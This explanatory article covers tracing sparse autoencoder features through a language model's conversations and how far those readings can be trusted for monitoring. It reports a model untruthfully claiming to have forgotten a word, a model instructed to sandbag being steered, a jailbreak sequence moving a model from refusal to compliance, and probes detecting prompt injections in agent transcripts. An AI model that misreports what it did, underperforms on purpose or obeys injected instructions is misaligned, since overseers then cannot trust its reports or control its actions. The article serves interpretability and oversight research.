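# Tracking a language model's internal state across a conversation with sparse autoencoder features, and how far the readings can be trusted

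## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what a reading can show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger network from a few active entries in a long dictionary. Researchers train SAEs on language models because the raw activations are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Many of the dictionary's entries, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in a computer program, or flattery. A feature has a value at every point in a text, so someone can trace a feature labelled "deception" or "distress" through a conversation in the hope of learning something that the model's replies leave out. Whether the trace can support such conclusions depends first on what the values measure.

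### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from the vector, partly by drawing on earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream, following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Layers also pass information to later layers through the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models' layers write features into small parts of the stream, and later layers read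 them from there.

A neuron is a single unit in a network that outputs a single number. Reading a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

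The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature a direction in activation space and lets those directions be almost at right angles. They trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored extra ones in directions that were not at right angles. This causes interference, because one active feature then looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

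Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network whose neurons each respond to only one thing, but gave up because training can favour neurons that respond to several, even without superposition. In a simple example, one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both A and B. Bricken and colleagues instead left the language model as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

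### The equations, with a small example

Call the activation vector at one token h. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. The SAE multiplies that row by h and adds a bias to get the feature's raw score. The function σ then sets negative scores to zero, and in some designs many positive ones too. The resulting list of feature values is z, and a "reading" is one entry of z. The decoder matrix W_dec holds a direction in activation space for each feature. To get the reconstruction ĥ, the SAE multiplies each direction by its feature's value, sums the results, and adds the bias b_dec.

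Suppose h = (2, 1). The SAE has three features with encoder rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and every encoder bias is −0.5. The raw scores are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and −2 + 1 − 0.5 = −1.5. Setting negative scores to zero gives z = (1.5, 0.5, 0), so the first two features are active and the third is inactive. If the active features have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and b_dec is zero, the reconstruction is ĥ = (1.5, 0.5), which differs from h by (0.5, 0.5).

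That remainder, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. It is part of what the language model computes with, and no feature accounts for it.

A feature thus has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which determines what it contributes. The two need not match in meaning. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared both vectors with the vocabulary of the open model Llama-3.1-8B. In the model's early layers, many features had encoder vectors that aligned with recognisable tokens, but almost none had decoder vectors that did. Knowing what activates such a feature is therefore little help in predicting which words it promotes.

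### How training keeps the list short

The early recipe uses ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone, and trains the SAE to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, punishes feature values for being large, which drives most of them to zero; the constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

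Because of the penalty, feature values that are too low can give a lower loss than the correct ones. In the example above, with λ = 1, the loss is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Removing the biases would give the values 2, 1 and 0 and a perfect reconstruction, but the loss would rise to 3. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the same bias in real SAEs, where the L1 penalty shrinks all positive activations toward zero.

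Their alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, our example keeps 1.5 and loses 0.5, so the middle feature now reads zero even though h has not changed.

TopK uses the same number of features for a comma as for a dense technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by applying the limit to a whole batch. In a batch of n tokens, training keeps the n × k largest values, whichever tokens they belong to. Suppose a batch contains our token and a second one with h = (0, 3), whose values are 0, 2.5 and 2.5. With k = 1, training keeps two values for the pair. Both belong to the second token, so ours has no active feature. A token's reading should not depend on what else is in the batch, so after training Bussmann and colleagues switch to a single fixed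 threshold, below which a value counts as zero. In their tests, such an SAE used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The design is still in use, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its SAEs this way.

A feature can read zero because of the text, or because the SAE limits how many features can be active or sets a minimum strength for active ones. The size of a value also depends on convention. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each raw value by the length of the feature's decoder vector, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the vectors. A reading of 1.5 from one SAE therefore cannot be compared directly with a reading of 3 from another.

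All of these recipes train the autoencoder for reconstruction and sparsity, and none of them refers to concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that whether an autoencoder has also recovered a particular structure in the model must be tested separately.

### How much the features leave out

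The error is large in real SAEs. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Variance is an imperfect measure of what an SAE misses, because a small part of the activations might matter a great deal to the output. Gao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their largest SAE in place of the original activations. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, but that measure compares it with erasing the residual stream altogether, which is worse than almost any reconstruction. The 10% figure seems less misleading. It also implies that a record of every active feature, with perfect labels, would still omit something the model uses to choose its words.

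### Where the labels come from

Training yields features that are numbered but not named. To label one, researchers run the language model and the SAE over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. This description is the feature's automatic label. An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand.

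Researchers can then check the label by having a language model predict, from the label alone, how strongly the feature will fire on new passages, and comparing the predictions with the true values. Or they can have the model grade how well the label fits each passage that activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for each of several features on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the whole context) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the activating text). For the features they showed, strong activations matched the label closely and weak ones matched it less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

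That grading starts from passages where the feature fires, so it cannot show how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues call this sensitivity and found it much harder to measure. They had also chosen the graded features for their straightforward interpretations. Labels fail in other ways too, which matter when choosing which features to track.

### From 512 neurons to production models

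In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one set of 4,096 features in detail. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported independent work on the same idea. It was not yet clear whether the method would work on a large model.

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues found that the method worked, at least in part, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model and since superseded. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active at a token on average. Many features were abstract. One fired on coding errors in several programming languages but not on typos in English prose. The Golden Gate Bridge feature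 fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images. The SAEs also had features for secrecy, sycophantic praise and treacherous turns, which gave the strongest reason to think an SAE might serve as a monitor.

The same work shows how incomplete a dictionary can be. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. The SAE's training text also contained no conversations in the chat format that Claude uses,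 which matters for anyone reading features in a chat.

Gao and colleagues followed within weeks with an SAE of 16 million features for GPT-4. *Llama Scope* (2024) extracted millions of features from Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights anyone can download.

### Three claims that a reading does not settle

In one experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word. The model claimed to have done so, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its context. Just before that reply, a feature labelled as internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum observed value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

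If we conclude that the model was torn about lying and that the feature detected this, we conflate three claims: that the model represents a conflict, that this representation affects its answer, and that the feature's firing predicts when the model will be untruthful.

The reading establishes only that h had a large enough component along one encoder row. Concluding that the model represents "conflict" also requires a label that stays accurate on texts other than those used to write it. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label backed only by selected activating examples as weak evidence. They ask for correct predictions on unseen texts with and without the concept and, for stronger support, on near misses, such as passages about difficult choices in which nobody is torn. Even a label that passes these tests does not establish whose conflict the feature represents. The strongest examples for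 this feature come from sentences such as "Wow, I am so torn", in which a character is speaking.

**The representation affects the output.** Showing this requires an intervention, because a feature's activation is a poor guide to its influence on the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then switched off each active feature in turn and measured the change in the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California was among the five most influential but ranked 97th by activation. The example is somewhat cherry-picked, as they acknowledge, but it shows that a list sorted by activation can place influential features far down.

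An intervention needs a comparison as well. Liu and Deng set a feature to zero and measured the change in the score of the token most closely tied to it. They did the same with a second feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of matched length but no coherent set of associated tokens. Zeroing the first feature produced the larger change in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This is good evidence of a causal effect, though they ran each test on the text where the feature fired most strongly, which is where an effect is most likely to appear.

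The forgetting experiment is weaker on this point because it forced the conflict feature to twice its maximum. The result of setting such an abnormal value doesn't show what effect the feature's normal value had when the model gave its false reply. Forcing up a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer, so the effect was not specific to the conflict feature. Interventions can also miss a feature that the model does use. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that removing such a feature may leave the answer unchanged if another pathway carries the same information.

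**The model will behave in a certain way.** This claim is about future conversations, so a good label or a successful intervention alone is not enough to support it. Testing it requires many conversations that were not used to choose the feature, some in which the model deceives and some in which it does not, and a count of how often the reading is correct. The reading should also be compared with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations. If the probe does as well, the SAE has added nothing to the prediction. The forgetting experiment used one prompt that reliably produced a false reply, so it does not show how often the conflict feature fires when the model is telling the truth.

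Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work does not show any feature to be useful for safety. They added that a feature for dangerous AI could become active for a benign reason, such as when the model explains to someone that its developers trained it to be harmless.

The three claims can also hold or fail in unexpected combinations. A feature may predict a behaviour well even if the model doesn't use it, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. That may be enough for someone who only wants an alarm, provided the correlation holds in new conversations. Someone who wants to know why the model gave a false answer still has to test what caused it.

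## Recording features over a conversation

A feature trace begins as a large table of numbers, with a row for every token and a column for every feature. If an SAE keeps 128 features active at each token, a chat of 250 tokens yields about 32,000 non-zero values from a single layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, puts the output for even short transcripts at thousands to millions of values, many of them about syntax or individual words. To tell whether "distress" rose between the third message and the eighth, a researcher must reduce this table to a few numbers, and some of the choices made in doing so can reverse the answer.

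### Layer

An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations of a particular layer, so choosing an SAE also means choosing a layer. Researchers who study whole conversations mostly record from the middle of the model or somewhat later. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses layer 19 of the open chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, about 70% of the way through the model.

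Some evidence suggests that the last layers suit this purpose less well. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a tool that splits each activation into a part predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. The predictable part came to account for most of the reconstruction around the middle of the model, but not at layer 26 of a Llama model, about 81% of the way through. They suggest that deep layers discard context the model no longer needs to choose the next token. If so, a lasting condition such as the topic or mood of a chat should be easier to find in the middle layers, but a single deep layer of one model is weak evidence for this.

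### Tokens

Readings on the user's tokens show how the model represents what it is reading. Someone who suspects the model of deceiving the user will care more about readings on the model's replies. The SAE needs to work well on whichever tokens they choose. Der and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on assistant turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much reconstruction error on user turns. Training on both kinds of turn cut the error on user turns by 53 to 63%.

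Some tokens in a turn carry more information than others. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that the activation at a full stop holds a summary of the preceding sentence, and that models gather facts about a person or place at the last token of the name. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that features tied to long stretches of text fire unusually often on punctuation and conjunctions, and that short-lived features fire more on nouns. Dropping punctuation to clean up a trace could therefore remove the most informative readings about the conversation as a whole.

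### Live or replayed

Researchers can record activations while the model writes, or save the transcript and run it through the model later. The two methods give essentially the same readings if the model and formatting are the same, because a transformer's activations at a token depend on that token and the ones before it, regardless of who wrote them. Replaying the transcript also lets researchers try another layer or SAE on the same conversation.

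Feature readings need a different interpretation when a model is reading text that another model wrote. Der and colleagues took their conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats with language models. The collection dates from 2023 and Qwen-2.5 from 2024, so other models wrote the replies and Qwen only read them. If a feature for wrong answers fires on one of these replies, that suggests Qwen recognises an error in another model's text. It doesn't show whether the feature would fire while Qwen was making an error of its own. Recognising the error may be enough for an external monitor, but it doesn't support a claim about the state of the model that wrote the reply.

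### From token values to one value per turn

The usual summaries of a turn are the sum, maximum or mean of a feature's values. A short turn in which the feature fires once, strongly, has a higher maximum than a long turn in which it is weakly active throughout, but the long turn can have a higher sum.

| Turn | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier: 10 tokens, one at 8 and the rest at 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
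| Later: 40 tokens, all at 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The feature's sum has grown by a factor of two and a half, while its maximum has almost vanished and its mean has fallen by more than a third. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The sum measures total activity, so it grows with the length of the turn. The maximum picks up a brief event, such as the one word that makes a statement false, but a single stray token is enough to raise it. The mean describes the typical token and dilutes anything brief. A published trace should be labelled with the measure it plots and the lengths of the turns.

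Dividing by length does not fully remove the effect of length, because long replies also contain different kinds of text. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) compared mean feature values in pairs of replies where human raters had chosen the less harmful one. Some features that were stronger in the rejected replies concerned crime or violence, but others concerned legal language, quotations and transition words. Bhalla and colleagues traced these to the raters' habit of preferring a short, irrelevant reply to a long, harmful one. The rejected replies were longer and had more room for quotations.

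### Averaging before encoding

We can also average the activations first and run the encoder once on the result. This differs from averaging the feature values because the encoder sets negative scores to zero. Suppose a feature has a bias of −1, and its encoder row gives 9 at one token of a ten-token turn and 0 at the other nine. Encoding each token gives one value of 8 and nine zeros, for a mean of 0.8. If we average first, the encoder row gives 0.9 and the bias lowers the score to −0.1, so the feature's value for the whole turn is zero.

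An ordinary SAE also reconstructs averaged activations poorly, since it was not trained on any. Der and colleagues measured this with a normalised error, which is the mean squared length of the reconstruction error divided by the mean squared length of the activation, both taken over the test set. A reconstruction of all zeros would score 1. Their ordinary SAE scored 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on activations averaged over a turn.

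They therefore trained an SAE on the means themselves. For a turn of T tokens with activations h_1 to h_T, the input is

h̄ = (1/T) Σ h_t

and training minimises ‖h̄ − dec(enc(h̄))‖², where enc and dec are the encoder and decoder. The architecture stays the same. Their turn-averaged SAE has 32,768 features and uses the BatchTopK rule with k = 128, so that a turn has about 128 active features however long it is. One pass over the data covers about 1.6 million turns, where the per-token SAE needed 266 million tokens. The error on turn means fell to 0.097. On single tokens it was 1.799, much worse than reconstructing nothing, so this SAE cannot say where in a turn something happened.

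Averaging activations over a turn is meant to preserve what recurs across it, such as topic, style or persona. Much of an activation concerns the current word and the next one, and those parts vary from token to token and largely cancel. Averaging therefore acts as a low-pass filter, so it also weakens the signal from a deception confined to three words.

To keep both kinds of information, Der and colleagues built a nested SAE on the model of Matryoshka SAEs, which train a small dictionary inside a larger one. The first 16,384 features must reconstruct the turn mean on their own, and the full 32,768 must reconstruct each token:

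L = Σ ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖² + α ‖h̄ − ĥ_inner‖²

Here ĥ_inner is the reconstruction of the mean from the inner features, and α, set to 1, controls the balance between the two aims. The nested SAE scored 0.116 on turn means and 0.167 on single tokens, close to the specialised SAEs on both. Two separate SAEs, one for the mean and one for each token's deviation from it, did worse, at 0.128 and 0.212. The two-SAE design also has a drawback for causal tests, because changing a turn-level feature shifts every token equally, and subtracting the mean removes that shift before it reaches the token-level SAE.

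### The wrong answer "95"

In the best-known example from this work, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. Two of the most active turn-averaged features had the automatic labels "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The per-token features with the largest sums over the turn concerned digits and arithmetic, and none of the top 128 had a label about errors. The nested SAE did have a feature for wrong answers to such puzzles.

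This is suggestive, but the labels may overstate what the features detect. Language models often fail at puzzles of this kind, so a feature that detected only the puzzle would have mostly wrong answers among its strongest examples and could be given the same label. The obvious check is to replace 95 with 88 and see whether the feature stops activating, but Der and colleagues do not report doing this. They also picked the example by hand from 316,000 held-out turns because it showed the contrast well.

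Two long documents, each 27,000 to 30,000 tokens, gave similar results, although they were about 150 times as long as the average training turn. For a paper on drawing grass in video games, the turn-averaged SAE gave features for computer graphics that were missing from the per-token list. Der and colleagues chose the two documents from about 50.

### Judging the feature lists

A broader comparison used 2,000 held-out turns. Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's Claude models, described each turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and certainty. The same model then judged the lists of feature labels. In one test it had to pick, from ten candidates, the turn that a list described. In others it chose the list that covered the description more completely, or ranked all five lists. A final measure computed how close the labels were in meaning to the 24 fields, without using a judge.

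| Features | Right turn out of ten | Wins on completeness | Average rank of five | Similarity to description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, summed | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Nested, summed | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

The per-token maximum is best at identifying a turn because it brings up rare, specific words. Turn averages give a fuller description, but their margin over the per-token maximum depends on the judge. They won 79.7% of direct comparisons in the main test (77% in Anthropic's shorter account). When Der and colleagues varied the judge, the figure ranged from 67.8% to 84.4% in three set-ups. It dropped to 50.6%, about chance, in a fourth, where they supplied the opening of Sonnet's answer. The labels are also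 not strictly comparable, because those for the two kinds of SAE come from differently formatted examples.

Completeness was measured against a description of the visible text. A feature list can therefore match the topic and tone of a reply perfectly and still contain nothing that a reader of the transcript would have missed.

### Tracing influence between turns

Turn-level features also make it easier to draw attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. With 128 features at each of four layers, the graph for a chat of ten turns and 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes at the turn level and 128,000 at the token level.

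Der and colleagues drew such a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the assistant first refuses, then complies and finally produces repetitive nonsense. They traced a path from the feature for repetitive text back through features for jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The per-token graph led back to features labelled "chemical compound names" and "JSON". They assembled the readable path by hand, after an algorithm had cut the full graph from 10.4 million edges to about 110,000. Qwen did not write the conversation, which comes from the same collection as the others, so the graph shows how Qwen processes the nonsense and not how another model came to write it.

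The less selective tests either favour the other designs or show little difference. In one, a user asked about one of twelve paragraphs in a system prompt (the standing instructions a chat model gets before the user writes). The relevant paragraph's share of the influence rose for all eight questions, by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and about equally with all three kinds of SAE. Der and colleagues then ran 36,000 interventions, in which they nudged a source feature and measured the change in the target feature. The estimated influences almost always had the right sign, but their sizes matched the measured effects less well for turn-averaged features than for per-token or nested ones. Turn-averaged features also accounted for the smallest part of the model's computation, and nested ones for the largest. The turn-averaged graph is probably the easiest to read, but it is less accurate.

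All of this comes from one fairly small model. Der and colleagues name larger models and much wider SAEs as the next step.

### Why standard SAEs treat each token alone

Averaging over a turn works around a feature of ordinary SAE training, which scores each token separately and usually shuffles the tokens first. Lubana and colleagues spell out what this assumes by reading the training loss as a statement about probability. Minimising squared error plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable feature values, given a prior belief about them. For the L1 penalty, the prior over a text of T tokens is

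P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σ_t Σ_i z_{t,i}) = Π_t exp(−λ Σ_i z_{t,i})

where z_{t,i} is the value of feature i at token t. The right-hand side is a product with one factor per token, which is what statistical independence means. Under this prior, a feature's firing at token 5 says nothing about token 6. The factors are also identical, so the prior expects as many active features at the end of a conversation as at the start.

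Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation, and that activations became more complex as a text went on. They also prove that if an SAE allows too few active features for the local complexity of the activations, it must use different sets of features for nearby activations. A trace would then show one feature switching off and another switching on, even though the model's state had hardly changed.

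The damage to reconstruction seems small. The SAE reads the whole activation at each token, which already contains information from the context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether feature values from the previous token could improve an ordinary SAE's reconstruction of the current one. Adding these values removed less than 1% of the remaining error. The same study found that after an ordinary feature fires, later activations stay aligned with its direction, and that this lasts longer in coherent documents than in a mix of sentences from different documents. But nothing in training encourages the SAE to represent a lasting condition with one feature rather than many word-specific ones, which is a problem for someone reading a trace. Three designs try to encourage this.

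### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and add a term to the loss that compares neighbouring tokens. For each text in a training batch, the high-level features at one token should resemble those at the previous token and differ from those in other texts. With s for similarity and N texts in the batch, half of the term is the average over texts i of

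−log [ exp s(z_t^i, z_{t−1}^i) / Σ_j exp s(z_t^i, z_{t−1}^j) ]

and the other half makes the same comparison in the opposite direction. The comparison with other texts is essential. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 to the right neighbour and 0.1 to the wrong one gives a loss of about 0.37. Features that never changed at all would be equally similar to both neighbours, for a loss of 0.69, so the SAE cannot satisfy the term by making its features constant.

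On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, simple probes identified a text's subject, and which text a token came from, more accurately from a Temporal SAE's features than from those of ordinary SAEs. The Temporal SAE reconstructed activations about as well. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages together, the strongest features changed at the joins and stayed fairly steady between them, though a few kept firing into the next passage. Because a Temporal SAE encodes each token's activation separately, this carry-over must come from the activation itself. The model may be retaining the earlier topic, or the features may just be imprecise.

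More continuous features capture less information about syntax. On the even smaller Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random one up to 25 places back raised probe accuracy for identifying the text by 0.11 and lowered it for parts of speech by 0.10. The split between high-level and low-level features is also fixed in advance, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found no clear difference in how long the two groups' signals lasted.

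### Temporal Feature Analysis

Temporal Feature Analysis, by Lubana and colleagues, instead splits the activation itself into a predictable part and a new part, h_t = p_t + n_t. An attention layer computes p_t using earlier activations, and an ordinary sparse code describes n_t. Only n_t has to be independent from token to token.

In stories, the predictable part was similar within an event and changed between events, while ordinary SAE features mostly grouped tokens by wording. The test closest to a conversation used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats. In a two-dimensional plot, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and moved smoothly from early tokens to late ones. Its path scored about 2 on a measure of crookedness, compared with 25 to 30 for ordinary SAE features. Most of the excerpts contained only one turn, so the result tells us more about position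 and speaker than about change over a long exchange.

The main drawback of this design is that its code is harder to interpret. The predictable part has no limit on how many features are active, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the full code had nearly 3,700 non-zero entries per token when the design was trained on Gemma-2-2B. Lubana and colleagues demonstrate automatic labels only for the new part, so the lasting information needed to trace "distress" would be in the predictable part, where features are unlabelled. Training can also fail because the new part suddenly takes over, which happened often on Llama models until Lubana and colleagues changed the sparsity rule.

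The two studies disagree about reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues found that their SAE reconstructs activations as well as an ordinary SAE does. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports 62% of variance explained on Gemma-2-2B, against 73% for an ordinary SAE. Its SAE was trained on half as many tokens, which may explain part of the gap, since the attention layer adds about a billion parameters to train.

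### Persistent SAEs

The third design lets each feature learn how long its signal should last. If a_t is the feature's ordinary value at token t, the decoder uses a running state

s_t = ρ s_{t−1} + (1 − ρ) a_t

where ρ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that training sets separately for each feature. With ρ = 0.9, a single spike of 8 puts the state at 0.8, and ten tokens later 0.28 remains. With ρ near zero, the state simply follows the current token. Most features ended up near that end. The study calls the 1% with the highest ρ slow and the lower half fast.

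*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its SAEs reconstruct activations about as well as ordinary ones. The slow features identified the current subject of a text almost as well as features the researchers had selected using the subject labels. But the slow features were harder to describe, and on Gemma-2-2B their automatic labels scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast features. The state is also less sparse than the values that feed it, with about 560 non-zero entries per token compared with 23. Because the state resets only at the start of a text, a reading early in the assistant's reply carries over some of the state from the user's message.

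Slow features might help a monitor detect a prompt injection after the model has read past it. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read, and the agent may act on it much later. The researchers replayed transcripts of Llama-3.3-70B agents through Gemma-2-2B. The transcripts came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. They used only failed attacks, so that a probe could not succeed by spotting a stolen password or a fraudulent transfer. They trained a probe at the last token of the suspect text and applied it, unchanged, up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the best detection at the suspect text, but their accuracy fell towards chance further on, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

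The running state probably did not carry the signal that far. Among the study's published examples, the slowest-decaying Gemma feature has ρ = 0.918, so its state halves about every eight tokens and is almost zero after 350. Unless other features have much higher values of ρ, the same features must have fired again along the way because Gemma's activations still held information about the injection. The study suggests that both the running state and repeated firing contributed. The probe was trained only on the suspect text, so the result also leaves open whether a probe trained on later tokens could have detected the injection from ordinary features.

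In a second step, the researchers asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred and shifted its activation at the end of the question along a direction built from each set of features. Slow features moved the answer most at every distance. This is evidence about how Gemma judges transcripts it reads. The researchers did not intervene on the Llama agents, and they do not claim that persistent features influenced what those agents did.

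## Choosing which features to follow and testing their labels

An SAE has thousands or millions of features, and a researcher can follow only a few through a conversation. Researchers commonly choose them in one of four ways: searching the labels, contrasting transcripts with and without the behaviour, training a probe on the feature values and keeping the features with the largest weights, or estimating how much each feature affects the output. All four can lead to a feature whose label is wrong or one that disappears when someone retrains the SAE.

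### Searching the labels

Searching a list of labels for "deception" is quick, but it finds only features whose labels use that word or a similar one, and it doesn't test whether those labels are accurate. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a small investigation published online, shows that a fitting label can be a poor guide to a feature's effect. The investigators told Llama-3.3-70B to sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, and then steered it with 15 features: five related to sandbagging, five related to expertise and five unrelated to either. Steering recovered up to about 25% of the model's true capabilities, but the features related to sandbagging did only slightly better than the unrelated ones. A feature labelled "Expressing or achieving the best/optimal performance" had no significant effect at any strength. The investigators acknowledge that steering may simply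 have added noise.

### Contrasting transcripts

Contrasting transcripts doesn't depend on labels. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used this method to look for features of reasoning in six open models. They collected passages of step-by-step reasoning and passages of ordinary web text, each 64 tokens long, and took every feature's maximum value in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

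d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

In the main experiments, the top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well. But reasoning text also contains more of certain words, such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that responds to the word "wait" would also rank highly.

Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity makes SAEs prone to favouring cues. In their simplified model, the activation on a reasoning passage has one constant component, the cue, and many small ones that vary with the phrasing. An L1 penalty shrinks every component by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the cue has size 1, each of 100 varying components has a typical size of 0.1, and the penalty takes off 0.2. Before the penalty, the varying components' combined squared size equals the cue's.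 Afterwards, the cue keeps 0.8 of its size, while about 95 of the varying components drop to zero and all 100 together keep about 1% of their combined squared size. The model is idealised, but it gives a reason to expect cues to fill the top of a contrastive list.

A contrast also misses any feature that is equally active in both sets. If a model represents the true answer whether or not it lies, the feature for that answer won't appear on a list of deception features, even though we would need it to explain the lie.

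Using the same transcripts to select and test features inflates the results, because some of the top features are there by luck. Ma and colleagues computed the averages above on the texts they had used for selection. If an SAE had 16,384 features, all unrelated to the behaviour and with independent, roughly normal values, the top 100 would still have an average d of about 0.13 with 1,000 passages on each side. That is small compared with what Ma and colleagues found, but with only 20 transcripts on each side the average would be about 0.9, which looks like a strong result. Choosing features on one set of conversations and measuring them on another avoids this problem. The split should be by conversation, or better still by scenario, since tokens from the same conversation share a topic and a style.

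### Ranking by probe weights or by effect

A probe trained on feature values gives each feature a weight, and the features with the largest weights are candidates to follow. This ranking depends on scale, because a feature with values around 50 needs only a tenth of the weight of one with values around 5 to influence the probe equally. The ranking is also unreliable when features are related. If two features always fire together with equal values, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5, so a useful feature can end up with no weight. A probe is also as likely as a contrast to rely on the word "wait".

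The simplest version of the probe uses only one feature. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, report an average accuracy of about 80% for such probes on an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature is therefore often a fair stand-in for a concept, but a trace based on it will still contain many errors.

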